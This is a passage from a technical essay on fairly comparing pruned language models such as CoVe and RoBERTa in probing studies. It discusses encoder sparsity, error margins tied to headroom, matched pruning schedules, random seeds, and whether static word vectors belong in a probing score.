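These figures exclude the decoder, which Nikoulina and colleagues also pruned. Suppose the decoder has 30 million weights and a 60 percent pruning rate applies to the encoder and decoder together. Pruning then removes about 20 million of 33.6 million weights. All of the removed weights could come from the decoder, or they could include every weight in the encoder. Real pruning can be quite uneven. When Movva and Zhao's model had lost 79 percent of its non-embedding weights, its encoder-decoder attention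 had lost only 55 percent. The encoder's sparsity is the most informative figure for probing.

### A protocol for comparing pruned models

A fair comparison would follow these steps:

1. List the weights that pruning leaves alone, and give the encoder's own sparsity. Otherwise the same percentage can describe very different amounts of damage.
2. Prune or freeze the same parts in every model. If only one model keeps its word table, a difference in scores may come from the tables.
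3. Publish the full, encoder-only and lexical scores at every pruning level. The full score alone can't distinguish an intact encoder from a good word table. A frozen table needs only one lexical score, but a pruned table needs a new one at each level.
4. Report the retained share with its margin of error. Raw drops look small wherever the word alone predicts most labels, and the share itself can be very imprecise on those tasks.
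5. Include tasks with large headroom, such as constituent labelling. If the encoder adds only 2 points to a score, pruning can't lower it by much more than that.
6. Match the pruning schedule, the training data and the probe's capacity, since each can change the scores.
7. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds, because two training runs can differ as much as two pruning levels.

For CoVe and RoBERTa, step 2 is harder than it sounds. CoVe's intact embedding table gives the encoder good inputs and also gives the probe GloVe vectors directly. To separate these effects, a researcher could test each model in all four combinations of table pruned or intact and static vectors appended or left out. If the appended vectors keep CoVe's scores steady, leaving them out should lower the scores even when the table is intact. If the encoder's good inputs keep the scores steady, pruning the table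 should lower the score without appended vectors. Appending or removing vectors requires training only new probes, but changing which weights are pruned requires retraining the networks.

### How headroom affects the margin of error

The rough margin of ±0.4 for CoVe's retained share on entities treated the headroom as exact, but the headroom has an error too. Write R for the retained share and H for the headroom, and suppose that the three scores behind R have independent errors of size σ. The error in R is then approximately

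σ_R = (σ / H) · √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

For any R between 0 and 1, the square root lies between 1.22 and 1.41, so the error depends mainly on σ and H. With a margin of error of 0.5 points on each score and a true share of 0.5, the headrooms that Tenney and colleagues measured for CoVe give:

| Task | Headroom | Margin of error in the retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1.9 | ±0.32 |
| Part of speech | 8.4 | ±0.07 |
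| Constituents | 25.4 | ±0.02 |

Reducing the entity margin to ±0.1 would take about ten times as many test names, so adding a task with more headroom is usually easier.

All three probes label the same test sentences, so the errors in their scores are not independent. A safer method is to draw many random samples of sentences from the test set, with replacement, and recompute all three scores and R on each sample. The spread of the results gives the margin of error, though it doesn't include differences between training runs.

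Part of speech is a poor choice as the only task. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, compares accuracy across eight groups of phenomena. Part of speech and other lexical properties have the largest positive effect on accuracy (0.12), while argument structure and negation have the most negative (−0.09 each). High accuracy alone doesn't prove that there is little headroom above the lexical baseline, but the lexical baselines for part of speech are also high.

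Testing the probe only on words absent from its training data should lower the static-embedding baseline. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tests its probe this way.

### Matching the models and repeating the runs

Some pruning methods damage a model more than others when removing the same percentage of weights. Su and Wang pruned 60 percent of LLaMA3-8B's weights and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 6.14 to 15.23 with SparseGPT, to 23.34 with Wanda and to 338,000 with magnitude pruning. When one model is pruned in one shot and another gradually, as with RoBERTa and CoVe, differences between them may likewise reflect the pruning schedule more than the models.

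Matching the amount of pruning at least removes one difference between the models. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) first compares models that lost 10 or 20 percent of their individual weights with models that lost at most 7 percent by having whole layers removed. It then repeats the comparison at equal rates of about 3 to 7 percent, and removing layers still does much more harm.

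Another option is to match models by performance, as *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) does by comparing quantized models with pruned ones of equal perplexity. This won't work for CoVe and RoBERTa because their losses come from different tasks. Training an LSTM and a Transformer on the same translation data would make this matching possible.

Even then, the two architectures may respond differently to pruning. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied eight pruning methods to BERT and to a bidirectional LSTM on four text-classification datasets. BERT lost more accuracy, especially when they removed 70 percent of the weights or more. Some of the contrast between CoVe's and RoBERTa's part-of-speech scores may therefore come from the architecture. (BERT was pretrained and the LSTM was not, which may also have contributed.)

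Fair comparisons also need to use the same probe and layer. As Movva and Zhao pruned their model, a linear probe's score for finding grammatical links between words rose from 90.5 to 92.1, while a perceptron's stayed at about 97, so pruning had only made the information easier for a linear probe to extract. Scores for syntax also rose in the encoder's first five layers but not in the sixth, so researchers who probed only the lower layers might have concluded that pruning improves a model's syntax.

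Repeated runs show which differences are due to chance. Prasanna and colleagues used five seeds per task and found that the surviving attention heads varied widely between seeds. Agreement was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Tropeano and colleagues trained 30 versions of each model and compared the majority answer of the pruned versions with that of the unpruned ones. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, removing half the weights by gradual magnitude pruning changed BERT's majority answer on 11 percent of test examples and the LSTM's on 5 percent. Many of these changes don't show up in average accuracy, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Their study took 9,840 runs and about 28,000 GPU hours, but five runs of a model as small as CoVe would be feasible.

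### When static vectors belong in the score

A score should include the static vectors if it is meant to measure how useful the whole representation is. The systems for which McCann and colleagues designed CoVe receive all 900 numbers. If a pruned CoVe still labels names as well as before, its users have saved memory and computing time without losing accuracy. They have no reason to care whether the answers come from GloVe or the encoder. People who use a pruned language model also run it with its embeddings, so Frantar and Alistarh are right to evaluate the whole model.

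These users should still check the lexical baseline. CoVe's encoder adds so little to GloVe on entities that someone who only needs to label names might do better to drop the encoder than to prune it.

Users who care about what a model can do with grammar should test its behaviour directly. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 32 language models and found that syntax probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of syntactic behaviour.

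A score meant to measure what an encoder has learned must exclude the static vectors appended to its output. Translation training never changed CoVe's GloVe vectors, so the information in them is not evidence that translation leads a model to learn grammar.

Unlike CoVe, which takes GloVe vectors as input, RoBERTa learned its word embeddings while predicting masked words. Any part-of-speech information in them therefore supports the rediscovery hypothesis as much as information in the layers above. Nikoulina and colleagues even test SGNS, which consists entirely of static vectors. Subtracting RoBERTa's embeddings would show what its layers add from context, but it would also discard part of the evidence for rediscovery. A fair test of the hypothesis would therefore use RoBERTa's full score and CoVe's encoder-only score, with a random encoder over GloVe to show how much of the encoder-only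 score comes from the input.
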